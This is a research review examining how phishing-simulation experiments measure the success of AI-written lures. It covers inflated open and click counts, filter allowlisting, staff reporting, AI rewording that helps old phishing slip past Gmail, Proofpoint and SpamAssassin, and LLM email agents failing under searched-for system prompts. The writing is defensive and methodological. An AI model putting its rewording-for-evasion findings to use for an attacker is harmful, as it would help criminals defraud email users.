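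Random assignment doesn't fully correct for opens recorded by software. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* reports an experiment in which a bank emailed its customers about wildfires. Some mail servers marked every message as opened, but the researchers argue that this doesn't affect their main analyses because it happened equally in both groups. Equal inflation won't create a false difference, but it does shrink a real one. If 40% of people would open one email and 30% the other, and software opens every email for half of the recipients, the recorded rates are 70% and 65%, a difference of five percentage points instead of ten.

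Removing automatic opens is difficult because they can look the same as real ones. Twilio SendGrid's *Understanding Apple Mail Privacy Protection and Open Events* says SendGrid flags Apple's automatic opens but gives the same flag to real opens by people who use Mail Privacy Protection, so deleting every flagged open also removes real ones. *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication to All of Us*, which reports on emails sent to participants in an American health study, switched to clicks as its main measure. Phishing researchers can avoid the problem by reporting clicks per email sent and treating opens as a rough diagnostic.

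### People who never saw the lure

If lures that land in junk folders are counted as delivered, the recorded click rate will be too low, possibly by more in one arm than in the other. Even after allowlisting, researchers should ask the organisation's mail administrators to check where each message went. At UC San Diego Health, mistakes in the exemption caused Microsoft to quarantine nearly all the lures for one group of untrained employees in each of two months.

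Ho and colleagues excluded the affected groups for those months. Each group contained about a quarter of the employees in the control arm, so if the normal click rate was 10%, keeping one would have lowered that arm's rate to about 7.5% for the month. That error of 2.5 percentage points is larger than the study's average training effect of 1.7 points.

Inactive accounts also lower the click rate. If both arms have the same share of them, the ratio between the arms' click rates stays the same but the difference shrinks, as it does with a filter that treats both arms alike. Random assignment should divide inactive accounts about evenly in a large study, but chance can leave small groups unbalanced. This is a concern in Heiding's studies, which had inactive volunteers. Even in a large study, dead addresses can be hard to distinguish from other delivery failures, as the unequal acceptance rates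 in the experiment by Czybik and colleagues showed.

Including unopened emails in the count can greatly lower the overall click rate. In one campaign described in *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital*, 56% of 5,198 emails had no recorded open. The click rate was 3% of emails sent and 7% of emails opened. These figures don't show how many of the unopened emails went to inactive accounts.

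Ho and colleagues used personnel records to remove people who were not active, full-time employees, and login records to remove anyone who never used the mail system during the study. These records are a better basis for exclusion than opens because they don't depend on which lure a person received, so using them shouldn't bias the comparison.

### Warnings and blocked links

Warning banners greatly reduced clicks in the experiment by Lain and colleagues, and a detailed warning that listed reasons for suspicion worked about as well as a short one. The true effect may be smaller, because the company added these warnings only to its simulated emails and employees could have learned to associate them with phishing exercises.

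If a mail system decides which messages get a banner, one arm may receive more banners than the other. Researchers can record which banner each email carried, or give every email the same one. Sending copies to test accounts inside the organisation would show what recipients see, except for banners that depend on a person's previous contact with the sender.

Link protection can block a page after a person clicks the link. The visit then never reaches the researcher's server, so the study counts that person as having resisted the lure. The click count therefore understates how many people the email persuaded, though it may correctly measure how many reached the phishing page. The error can differ between arms if they use different web addresses, or if security software blocks one address partway through the experiment. Using the same domain for both arms reduces this risk, and the security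 product's log may record the blocked visits.

### When a colleague reports the email

Once someone reports a phishing email, the security team can remove it from other inboxes. A simulation that leaves every copy in place therefore records some clicks that a real attacker would not get, especially on lures that people report quickly.

Lain and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on how quickly and accurately staff report suspicious emails. During the 15-month experiment, employees could report emails with a button in Outlook, and they reported 11,035 (9.4%) of the simulated phishing emails. About 10% of the reports came within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30–40% within half an hour.

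The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 people at a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and at least one report would very probably arrive within five minutes. That seems optimistic if only eight people report it. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance that at least one does is 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25.

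They put the average accuracy of reports at 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. These figures evidently include the simulated emails. Of the 7,191 other emails that staff reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so only about 18% were phishing or other threats. A second filter checked the reports automatically and left about 1.5 emails a day for people to review, so the company could handle many false alarms.

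An outside provider's phishing-exercise system sent the simulated emails, and the researchers' description of the set-up doesn't mention exempting them from the company's filter. The overall click rate of 5.67% is a share of all 117,864 emails sent, so any missing lures would have lowered both the click rate and the reporting rate. They matter less for the reporting times, which the researchers measured only on emails that people received.

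The study doesn't show how many clicks removing emails would prevent. The emails went out at random times over many months, so the researchers had to estimate how staff would respond to a mass campaign. But in the last five months of the study, reports pointed to 252 real campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails, that the company could have detected soon after they began.

Rozema and Davis compared the timing of reports and clicks. The median report came 21 minutes after sending, and the first report came before the first click for nine of 17 lures. For those nine, the security team typically had about 30 minutes to act. The true number may be higher than nine, because a single automatic visit by a scanner on arrival is enough to record a lure as clicked before anyone reports it.

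Reporting could greatly affect comparisons between AI and human writers. One report may be enough to find every copy of a generic lure, but a personalised campaign sends each person a different text. Lain and colleagues tested only broad campaigns, and Rozema and Davis say it is unclear how useful early reports are against spear phishing. If AI-written emails are harder to find and remove, a study that doesn't remove reported emails will understate their advantage. Researchers who record the time of every click and report can at least estimate how many clicks removal would have prevented under a given response time.

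### Clicks or passwords

Many of these problems are less serious if a study counts people who enter a password rather than people who click. A scanner that only follows links won't fill in a login form. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* counts people as having failed only if they submitted their credentials, because people commonly open a website to judge whether it is legitimate. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which covers 192,840 simulated emails, notes that an employee who clicks on a lure may still report it afterwards.

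Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, cites an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks as evidence that organisations should measure credential leaks and reporting as well as clicks. The analysis comes from Pistachio, which sells phishing simulations and training. According to Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, the company sent 2,473,158 simulations to 1,288 organisations over a year, but its findings come from 123,692 users at 648 of them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, reports that the analysis of how behaviour changed during training covers 354,962 simulations.

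Pistachio argues that a falling click rate may only show that employees have learned to recognise familiar tests, and recommends looking at clicks, credential leaks and reports together. Between the six-month and twelve-month stages, clicks fell by 27%, credential leaks by 41% and reports by 19%. The company emphasises that users at twelve months reported emails almost twice as often as they clicked, but this ratio improved only because clicks fell faster than reports. Users also received 20% fewer simulations at the later stage. If the declines are per user, this alone could explain the drop in reports and much of the drop in clicks. The groups of people measured at the two stages also partly differ.

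The argument for measuring more than clicks is still sound and doesn't depend on these trends, but counting password entries has its own problems. Some people type in false details, which Lain and colleagues could not distinguish from real ones because the company did not check passwords. They recorded 6,680 clicks and 4,885 "dangerous actions", such as submitting credentials, a ratio of 73%. That figure is too high because three of the eight lures used attachments, and for those the company could count a click only if the person also enabled the malicious content.

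Password entry is also rarer than clicking. In Fortra's phishing simulations, 5.42% of 14 million recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, according to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026). At those rates, a study that counts passwords needs nearly three times as many people as one that counts clicks to detect the same ratio between AI and human lures. Some attacks don't need a password. Ho and colleagues counted a click as a failure partly because some of their lures imitated attacks that download malware when someone opens the link.

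## Does AI-written text get through real filters more or less often?

Filter tests suggest that AI can help an old phishing email get past a filter by rewording it. They don't show whether a new AI-written phishing email gets through more often than a new one written by a competent person. It could plausibly get through more or less often, and without knowing the relative pass rates, we can't use a comparison of click rates to judge which attacks succeed more often overall.

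### How the writing could matter

AI makes text easy to vary, and Eze and Shamir (2024) point out that attackers can use it to send each victim a different email, which makes the scam harder to identify before it arrives. AI also makes fewer spelling and grammar mistakes. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a review by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026), reports that AI-written phishing can resemble legitimate business writing in sentence length and range of vocabulary.

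AI-written email could pass filters much more often than a crude message sent to everyone. But AI may barely improve the pass rate of a skilled attacker who writes each email by hand, because that attacker already avoids both mistakes and duplicates, though it may save them a great deal of time.

AI text can also make an email easier to catch. Eze and Shamir found that machine-learning tools could identify AI-generated phishing with high accuracy from the text alone. Emails that one model writes from the same instructions may share a structure that a filter could learn, even when the wording differs. Filters can also use language models, which may recognise a fraudulent request however well it is phrased.

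A tool that recognises AI writing doesn't necessarily recognise phishing. Many people now use AI for ordinary email, so a filter that treats AI style as suspicious will also block legitimate mail.

Filters check sender reputation, authentication, links and sending volume, none of which depend on the prose. Suppose these checks stop 60 of every 100 lures from either writer, and content checks then pass 80% of the remaining AI lures and 50% of the remaining human ones. If each writer's lures are sent to 100 people, 32 AI lures and 20 human lures arrive. The AI lures arrive 1.6 times as often, the same ratio as with content checks alone, but the difference is 12 lures per 100 instead of 30. A test that changes the sender or the links along with the writer can't isolate the effect of the writing.

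### What two universities' filters show

Czybik and colleagues report that a university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails, which would be a pass rate of 99.97%. The figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain which emails it covers or how they reached the filter.

The number 3,949 matches none of the paper's other counts. The closest is 4,010, the number of personalised emails the AI generated for the cost estimate. The filter test may have covered most of those emails, but this is a guess.

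A bigger problem is that Czybik and colleagues whitelisted the sending server, "ensuring that no emails are flagged during delivery". At that point they refer the reader to the passage with the 3,949 emails. Perhaps they ran a separate test without the exemption and found that the filter would have passed nearly everything anyway. But the figure could also come from the exempted mail, and would then be almost no evidence of how the filter treats an outside attacker. Until the researchers clarify this, the figure is weak evidence that the exemption made no difference to their click rates.

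Even a test without the exemption would not isolate the effect of AI, because the paper gives no separate results for human-written emails. It attributes the low detection rate to the human-like quality of the messages, "whether produced manually or by LLMs" (large language models). If the filter passed practically all of both kinds, AI-written and human-written emails got through at nearly the same rate at that university. The paper also doesn't report how much ordinary phishing the filter catches under the same conditions. The links led to a harmless training page, so a link scanner had nothing malicious to find, which alone could explain why many of the emails got through.

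The other university study is even less informative about filters, although evaluating them was a stated aim of its early version. *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing defences missed the AI-written emails and that the study's own detector caught them. But the emails were sent through the university's phishing-training platform, which bypassed the filters in the later experiment, so the existing defences may never have checked them. The security team's view that AI-written emails are harder to filter is an informed opinion and was not based on a measurement.

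To test detectors, the researchers had an AI rewrite human-written emails and checked whether software could tell the two versions apart. The detector scored 98.96 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of target emails a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The test measures how well software recognises AI text, so in a mail system the same software could flag a colleague's AI-written meeting invitation and miss a phishing email that a person wrote.

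The university's real phishing traffic does give a miss rate, about 5%, but nobody sorted those attacks by who or what had written them.

### Test emails sent to commercial filters

*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (Opara, Modesti and Golightly, 2025) tested 63 GPT-4o-written phishing emails on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. According to Teesside University's summary of the study, Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%, while Yahoo blocked 90%. Delivery could therefore be very uneven in a study whose volunteers use different providers.

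Yahoo blocked by far the most phishing email, but it also blocked many legitimate messages. The researchers sent harmless AI-written emails too, and Yahoo marked 58–66% of them as spam, while Outlook let them all through. Neither filter was good at telling phishing from harmless email in this test. Yahoo was only about 24–32 percentage points more likely to block a phishing email than a harmless one, and Outlook only about four points.

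Yahoo's filter seems more likely to have reacted to something else about the test messages, such as an unfamiliar sender, than to AI style. If it blocked most harmless AI-written email in everyday use, Yahoo's customers would presumably have noticed. Sending human-written messages in the same way would help to separate the two explanations. The study compares providers, not writers, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's phishing passed more often than a person's would have.

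*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares phishing emails with AI-reworded versions of the same emails. The originals were 600 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, a public archive long used by researchers, and 400 from a collection of advance-fee fraud, in which a stranger typically promises a large sum of money. GPT-4o reworded them to make them harder to detect, once from instructions alone and once with examples. The researchers tested all the versions, along with equal numbers of legitimate emails, on Gmail, the commercial filter Proofpoint and the open-source filter SpamAssassin.

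The researchers evidently swapped some labels in their published counts. Each test used 600 phishing emails, so the numbers caught and missed should add up to 600, but the columns with those labels add up to 584, 614 and 690 for Gmail. The columns labelled as legitimate emails passed and phishing emails missed do add up to 600. They are also the ones that change when the phishing is reworded, although the legitimate emails stayed the same. The rates below therefore assume that this second pair of columns describes the phishing emails.

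| Collection | Filter | Original phishing missed | Reworded from instructions, missed | Reworded with examples, missed | Legitimate email flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazario | Gmail | 1.8% | 6.8% | 19.5% | 4.5% |
| Nazario | Proofpoint | 1.3% | 7.7% | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| Nazario | SpamAssassin | 4.0% | 9.2% | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Advance-fee fraud | Gmail | 1.0% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Advance-fee fraud | Proofpoint | 0.3% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
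| Advance-fee fraud | SpamAssassin | 1.0% | 10.8% | 15.0% | 5.5% |

Afane and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which counts legitimate and phishing emails together. On the Nazario emails, Gmail's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% at worst. The change is much larger for an attacker, because the number of phishing emails that got through rose from 11 to 117, a pass ratio of nearly 11.

The three filters still caught between 77% and 94% of the reworded phishing emails. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) therefore overstates the result when it cites this study as evidence that traditional filters "fail" against AI-reworded attacks.

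A pass ratio of 11 also can't be applied to the click experiments. The original emails are old and publicly available, so filters have had years to learn them, and any substantial rewording might have helped the emails get through. Afane and colleagues didn't ask a person to reword the same emails, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of new text. The study also tested AI rewriting meant to avoid detection, whereas the AI in most click experiments was used to persuade a reader. Wording that gets an email past a filter might also make it less compelling.

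Gmail let through 86% of GPT-4o's phishing emails in one of these studies and at most 20% in the other. One study used new emails, while the other used reworked versions of old scams, whose basic stories a filter may still have recognised. The sending accounts and links may also have differed. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often an AI-written phishing email reaches a Gmail inbox.

Sending an email to a live account is more realistic than feeding its text to a program, but it doesn't recreate the original attack. Afane and colleagues kept the sender, recipient, subject and body of each old email, but could not reproduce the criminals' servers or the servers' reputations. In the original attacks, a filter might have stopped many of these messages before it looked at the text.

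### Tests on text alone

Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors on public collections of human-written and AI-written email, without sending any of it. Five detectors came from academic research, and the other five included SpamAssassin and Rspamd, open-source filters that many mail servers use. Nine of the ten scored lower on the AI-written collections, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

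| Detector | Score on human-written email | Score on AI-written email |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet (academic) | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that more phishing gets through, because the coefficient also falls when a detector flags more legitimate email. Chen and colleagues warn that the collections differ in more than authorship, so the lower scores may partly reflect unfamiliar data. SpamAssassin and Rspamd also normally use information about the sender and the server, which a collection of texts mostly lacks. Their low scores even on human-written email suggest that this kind of test leaves out much of what makes them useful.

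The researchers avoided the problem of unlike collections in two further comparisons. In the first, they used different AI-based methods to reword the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet scored 0.74 with one method and 0.46 with another, while SpamAssassin scored 0.23 with the first and 0.42 with the second. Rewording that makes phishing harder for one filter to detect can therefore make it easier for another.

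In the second comparison, Chen and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing emails. Every detector's catch rate changed, rising for some and falling for others. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the emails written by a DeepSeek model, while another academic detector caught 87.8% of them. AI-written phishing evidently has no single pass rate, and results from GPT-4 may be a poor guide to a newer model or one from another company.

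Opara and colleagues developed the detector that caught 87.8%. It identifies phishing from 60 features of writing style, such as the number of commands and the complexity of sentences. In their own test, it classified 96% of emails correctly. When Chen and colleagues ran it without retraining on eight other sets of AI-written phishing and legitimate email, its scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.23. Its high catch rate on DeepSeek's emails came with a score of only 0.20, so it must also have flagged a lot of legitimate email. A detector that does very well on 63 phishing emails from one model may have learned patterns specific to that model or that collection.

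Chen and colleagues also looked at why AI text might confuse detectors. They scored each email for persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority or claims that time is short. Among human-written emails, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every combination of techniques they reported, but most of these differences disappeared or reversed when AI wrote the emails. AI made the phishing more persuasive, but for most combinations it changed legitimate emails even more.

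Phishing may be getting harder to filter partly because ordinary senders use AI too. If legitimate mail increasingly resembles AI-written phishing, a filter trained on older mail may let more phishing through even if attackers change nothing. A test that compares AI-written phishing only with old, human-written legitimate mail would miss this effect and probably make detection look easier than it is.

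### Language models as detectors

A language model can also judge whether an email is phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested this with five models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. The models did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its purpose.

The catch rate is impressive, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence. The true false alarm rate could be as high as 18%, and even 1% would cause serious trouble in practice. The university that worked with Bethany and colleagues delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days. A 1% false alarm rate would mean wrongly flagging some 300,000 of them, compared with the roughly 41,000 phishing emails the university removed in that period after its filters had initially missed them.

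Rewording can also help scam emails get past language models. Afane and colleagues tested five models, all now old, on the 400 advance-fee fraud emails. GPT-4 missed one of the originals and 35 of the emails reworded with examples. Gemini missed 14 of the originals and 89 (22%) of the reworded emails.

Toth and colleagues tested newer language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen 2.5 72B, on a much larger collection. They took 3,300 real emails, divided into phishing, spam and valid mail, and had an AI write six variants of each, which made 23,100 emails including the originals. Each model classified every email twice, first from its subject and body alone and then with the sender, links and attachment names added.

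| Model | Information given | Phishing classified as valid | Valid email classified as phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Subject and body | 33 | 398 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sender, links and attachment names added | 13 | 215 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Subject and body | 1,190 | 29 |

With the additional information, Qwen's count of missed phishing fell to 882. If the three classes are about equal in size, Gemini classified only 0.4% of the phishing as valid mail when given the text alone, but it flagged about 5% of the valid mail as phishing. Qwen missed around 15% of the phishing but flagged very little valid mail. Reporting only the catch rate can make the stricter model look better than it would be in use.

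Rewording no longer helped against Gemini, the stronger model, which classified the AI-written variants as accurately as the originals or up to two percentage points better. Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals. The variants kept each email's purpose, which Gemini may have recognised despite the new wording. But they were written to provide varied test data, not to beat a particular filter, so an attacker's rewording might still have worked.

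The benefit of adding the sender and links is probably exaggerated. Most of the public emails lacked full details, so an AI filled them in. The researchers told it to use deceptive or invented web addresses in reworded phishing emails, and allowed it to use real ones in legitimate emails. Real attackers sometimes send from accounts they have taken over, which would make this information much less useful. Still, the comparison shows how much a text-only test can leave out.

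The labels in such collections can also be wrong. When given the additional information, Gemini classified all seven versions of one "phishing" email as valid. The researchers investigated and found that the original was a genuine inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so Gemini's correct classifications had been scored as errors.

A language model's performance also depends on its instructions. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests AI agents that handle email under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. With the worst instructions, agents failed on more than 97% of the AI-written phishing emails. This rate is not typical, because the researchers searched for instructions that would cause failures. Still, a figure such as Claude's 97.25% applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and an organisation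 that gives the same model different instructions may get a very different result.

### AI-written email in real attacks

Tests can use emails that no criminal would send, so researchers have also looked for AI text in real attacks. Barracuda Networks, a security company, analysed malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025 with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, eCommerceNews Australia reported. The team presented the research at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. By April 2025, AI had written 51% of the spam, according to the researchers' account on SmarterMSP, a trade website. AI use also rose in business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone like a manager or supplier, but remained less common than in spam.

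Nobody can observe who wrote these emails, so the researchers trained software to recognise AI text. They assumed that people wrote nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of those older emails that the software labels as AI-written is therefore an estimate of its false-alarm rate. The method is sensible, but it assumes that human spammers have not changed their style for other reasons since 2022. If the software misses some AI text, particularly text that someone has edited, the true share of AI-written emails is higher than 51%.

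Chen and colleagues cite a much larger industry estimate, that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because "signs of AI use" could include an email that a person wrote and an AI only corrected.

Neither figure shows whether AI helps an email get past a filter. A collection of known malicious emails contains only those that a filter caught or somebody recognised later. Suppose attackers send 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written emails, and the filter catches 60% of the AI-written ones and 90% of the human-written ones. The collection then contains 600 AI-written and 900 human-written emails, so AI appears to account for 40% of attacks, but it wrote 80% of the 500 emails that got through.

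If filters catch AI text more easily, the observed AI share is too high instead of too low. With the same two catch rates, an observed share of 51% could mean that AI wrote 61% of all the emails sent, if its emails are harder to catch, or 41%, if they are easier to catch. Adding emails that users report helps only partly, because people don't report the lures that fool them.

The growth in AI-written spam is also poor evidence that AI text passes filters more often. AI saves spammers time and money, so they would have reason to use it even if its pass rate were slightly lower. To measure pass rates from real traffic, researchers would need to know how many AI-written and human-written messages attackers sent, including those nobody identified as malicious.

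Attackers can also revise blocked emails and may eventually get one through, which a test with a fixed set of messages doesn't measure. The pass rate of a first attempt can therefore understate a persistent attacker's success, though repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to recognise the sender.

A pass rate measured before a filter has seen much AI-written phishing may soon be out of date, because filters change. When Afane and colleagues retrained three simple detectors on phishing emails that GPT-4 and Llama 3 had reworded, the detectors' accuracy on reworded emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the best reached 94.4%. The improvement might be smaller on emails from other models, since the training and test emails came from similar ones.

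## How far can a click rate support a claim about a whole attack?

Anyone who uses an experiment's click rate to describe real attacks is assuming something about how many lures arrive, often without noticing. In *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), Microsoft puts the click rate of phishing campaigns that use AI at 54%, 4.5 times its figure for traditional phishing, and writes that AI may make them up to 50 times as profitable.

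These numbers match the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which 14 of 26 volunteers (54%) clicked on the AI's unedited emails. In its *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) cites their paper for the profit estimate. A Microsoft summary of the report puts the 54% next to a statistic about 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, so a reader could easily mistake the click rate for one the company observed in criminal campaigns. The experiment did not measure how many criminals' emails reach an inbox.

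### Upper limit or lower limit

Google argues that tests with the filters off overstate the risk, because the likelihood of a click is then "artificially maximized". Moriarty, in *Phishing Tests*, adds that many organisations send their tests through an internal mail server. Those emails skip the checks on the sender's domain, and staff may not see the usual warning about outside mail. On this view the measured click rate is an upper limit, because the same people would click less often if the same emails came from a real outsider.

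That reasoning is sound for those emails and those people, but an attacker with AI might achieve more with a better model or less wary targets. Heiding and Lermen also point out that attackers can try several models and emails on a small group and then send only the ones that work. In their study of older people, four of the nine emails got no clicks. A study's average can therefore be lower than the rate a selective attacker would get, even without improving the emails.

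Czybik and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound. They used small models and limited the AI to the first five search results for each person and to pages anyone can read without logging in. They also warned staff in advance, and they cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who received no such warning clicked more often. These choices probably lowered the click rate, but whitelisting the server can only have raised it.

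Which effect is larger depends on the filter. The researcher who wrote spear-phishing emails by hand got clicks on 24.2% of those accepted, compared with 10.4% for the AI. If a stronger model could match the researcher, an attacker using it would still have to get 43% of the emails into inboxes to reach 10.4 clicks per 100 sent. If the filter let fewer through, the supposed lower bound would be too high. The claim probably holds at the university in the study if its filter passes nearly everything, but the reported filter test is too unclear to establish that.

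Czybik and colleagues also treat the researcher's click rate as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. This is hard to defend, because the researcher spent at most seven minutes on each person, and a better model could read more and revise its drafts without tiring.

Google keeps the emails and recipients the same and asks what would happen with the defences restored, while Czybik and colleagues keep the defences the same and imagine a better-equipped attacker with less wary targets. Real attacks differ from the experiment in both respects, so the click rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it overstates or understates a real attack's success.

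### Does the ratio carry over?

A more modest claim is that only the ratio between AI and human click rates applies to real attacks. Many of the checks that stop phishing depend on the sender, the server and the link. If the AI-written and human-written emails have all three in common, these checks should stop the same share of each, so both click rates would fall but their ratio would stay the same.

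This is the best argument for applying allowlisted results more widely, but it holds only if the remaining checks also treat both writers' emails alike, a click on either kind is equally dangerous, and the filter does not remove one writer's most tempting lures while leaving the other's. The first of these is still a guess, because no filter test has yet compared new AI-written emails with new emails by a competent person under the same conditions.

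How well a click rate reflects the success of a whole attack depends on the comparison. In the matched experiment by Bethany and colleagues, the emails differed in little besides wording that a filter could treat differently. But the two writers' click rates were so close that even filtering based on wording could decide which writer did better overall.

The comparison between personalised and generic emails is less likely to carry over unchanged to a whole attack. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the AI wrote a different email for each person, while the researchers sent each generic email to more than 2,000 addresses. A filter that recognises repeated text would catch the generic emails more easily. The advantage of personalising, about 1.8-fold among comparable recipients, could therefore be larger when measured per email sent.

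Heiding and colleagues go further and conclude that unique emails make signature detection, which looks for known malicious content, obsolete, but they did not test this. It may be true of text, but a filter can also recognise a repeated sender or link, which rewording the email does not change.

With the fewest assumptions, a click rate measures how people respond to a lure that has arrived. This interpretation requires only that delivery was similar in each arm and that people, rather than software, made the clicks. A security team can't use it to predict how many incidents to expect. It does help to answer whether a model can write as convincingly as a skilled person, which matters because skilled writing used to take an attacker a lot of time. To support a broader claim, a study needs evidence about a particular attacker and filter.

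### Which attacker the study represents

Bypassing the filter distorts the click rate least when the study represents an attacker who has taken over an account inside the organisation. Mail from a genuine account passes reputation and authentication checks anyway, so the click rates measured by Bethany and colleagues may be fairly close to what this attacker would get per email sent. A university is also a realistic setting for such an attack, since Microsoft reports that research and academia accounted for 39% of the identity compromise incidents it observed in the first half of 2025.

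The click rate doesn't include the money or effort needed to get the account, but an attacker may be able to buy one. Microsoft cites a count of 368 "access brokers", criminals who break into organisations and sell the access, with more than 4,000 victims in a year. Email platforms made up 6% of the kinds of access on offer. The number of colleagues who would believe a message from that account limits the attack more than the filter does.

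An attacker with a well-regarded outside domain and only a few targets, such as someone who has taken over an account at a partner organisation, faces more obstacles than one using an internal account. The email would probably pass reputation and authentication checks, but checks on impersonation, content and links could still stop it, and the recipient might see a note that the sender is new. With so few messages, though, the filter has little to compare. An experiment that bypasses the filter leaves out more of this attack than of one from an internal account, but nobody has measured how much more.

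The closest evidence, though not an exact match, comes from the researcher's 100 handwritten emails at the German university and the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which had about 25 volunteers in each group. The volunteers cited the sender as a reason for suspicion more often than anything else, which the researchers attribute to the unfamiliar domain they had to use. A message from a known partner would not raise that suspicion, so it might get more clicks once it arrived.

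This attacker may also be responsible for much of the damage. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. The estimate comes from a security vendor, and "linked to" is vague, but if it is roughly right, a pass rate averaged over all phishing would mostly describe the less damaging attacks.

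A click rate measured with the spam filter bypassed is least informative about bulk attacks. In the 2008 spam study by Kanich and colleagues, far fewer than 1% of the test messages reached an inbox at Gmail. Large providers also see enough mail to notice what a campaign's messages have in common. *Understanding why phishing attacks are so effective and how to mitigate them* (Bursztein and Oliveira, 2019) reported that Gmail was blocking more than 100 million phishing emails a day, and Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reported 5 billion emails screened daily. Neither figure gives a pass rate, because the phishing that got through isn't counted. But multiplying an allowlisted click rate by a million addresses would almost certainly give far too many victims.

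In relative terms, AI could still improve end-to-end results more for the bulk sender than for the others, because repeated text is one of the things that exposes mass phishing and AI makes it easy to avoid. Allowlisted experiments describe the bulk sender's results least accurately.

The attacker in the main experiment by Czybik and colleagues falls between the last two. They describe an outsider who writes individually to thousands of people at one institution but reuses the same domains. The texts resemble targeted phishing, but the volume and repeated senders resemble a bulk campaign. Whitelisting probably matters more for these emails than for a few dozen sent to carefully chosen people.

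### Adding delivery to an economic model

To estimate the expected revenue from an email, Heiding and colleagues multiply the payoff from a successful attack by the probability of a click and by the conversion rate, the chance that a click leads to money. For their fully automated emails they use $136, 53.8% and 2.35%, which gives about $1.72. They compare this with a cost of one minute of labour plus $0.05 for running the AI and sending the email.

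They treat spam filters only as an extra sending cost of one cent per email, with no allowance for emails that never arrive. The model can be extended with a pass rate:

> profit per email sent = pass rate × payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost per email

The attacker breaks even when the pass rate equals the cost per email divided by the revenue per inboxed email. The paper uses hourly wages of $5.47 for Russia and $34.55 for the United States. At those wages, a minute of labour plus the $0.05 comes to about $0.14 or $0.63 per email, which the attacker pays whether or not the email arrives.

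| Conversion rate | Revenue per inboxed email | Break-even pass rate, Russian wage | Break-even pass rate, US wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.44 | 32% | Cannot break even |
| 2.35% | $1.72 | 8% | 36% |
| 7.9% | $5.78 | 2% | 11% |

At the middle conversion rate, an attacker on the Russian wage would make money even if the filter stopped nine out of ten emails, while an attacker on the US wage would start to lose money once the filter stopped about two-thirds. Automation makes the attack less sensitive to filtering because each lost email wastes little effort. Elsewhere, the paper describes the fully automated process as needing no manual time. Without the minute of labour, an attacker on either wage would break even if about 3% of emails passed the filter.

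The 53.8% click rate is a weak point in this calculation because it comes from 26 volunteers and is a share of all emails sent, including any that filters stopped. If filters did stop some, the click rate among inboxed emails was higher and the break-even pass rates are lower than the table shows. But few attackers would get such a high click rate on a large scale. With the 10.4% that Czybik and colleagues measured, revenue falls to 33 cents per inboxed email. The break-even pass rate then rises from 8% to 42% at the Russian wage, and at the US wage the attacker can't break even.

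The conversion rate is even less certain. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for phishing, so they used one from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35%. Their low figure comes from real estate and their high one from food and beverages. A shopper who converts has chosen to pay for something, whereas a phishing victim may enter a password that the attacker then fails to turn into money.

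Other evidence suggests that the true conversion rate could be well outside the paper's range. In the matched experiment by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of the people who clicked then entered data. Microsoft reports that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, blocks access more than 99% of the time even when an attacker has a valid password. If that held for every password entered, conversion could not exceed 0.44%, which is less than the paper's lowest value. Without multi-factor authentication, conversion could be many times higher than 7.9%, although some stolen accounts would be worthless. Some phishing attacks also steal the second proof, so the 99% figure would not hold against all of them.

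Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate profits, because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They also warn that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

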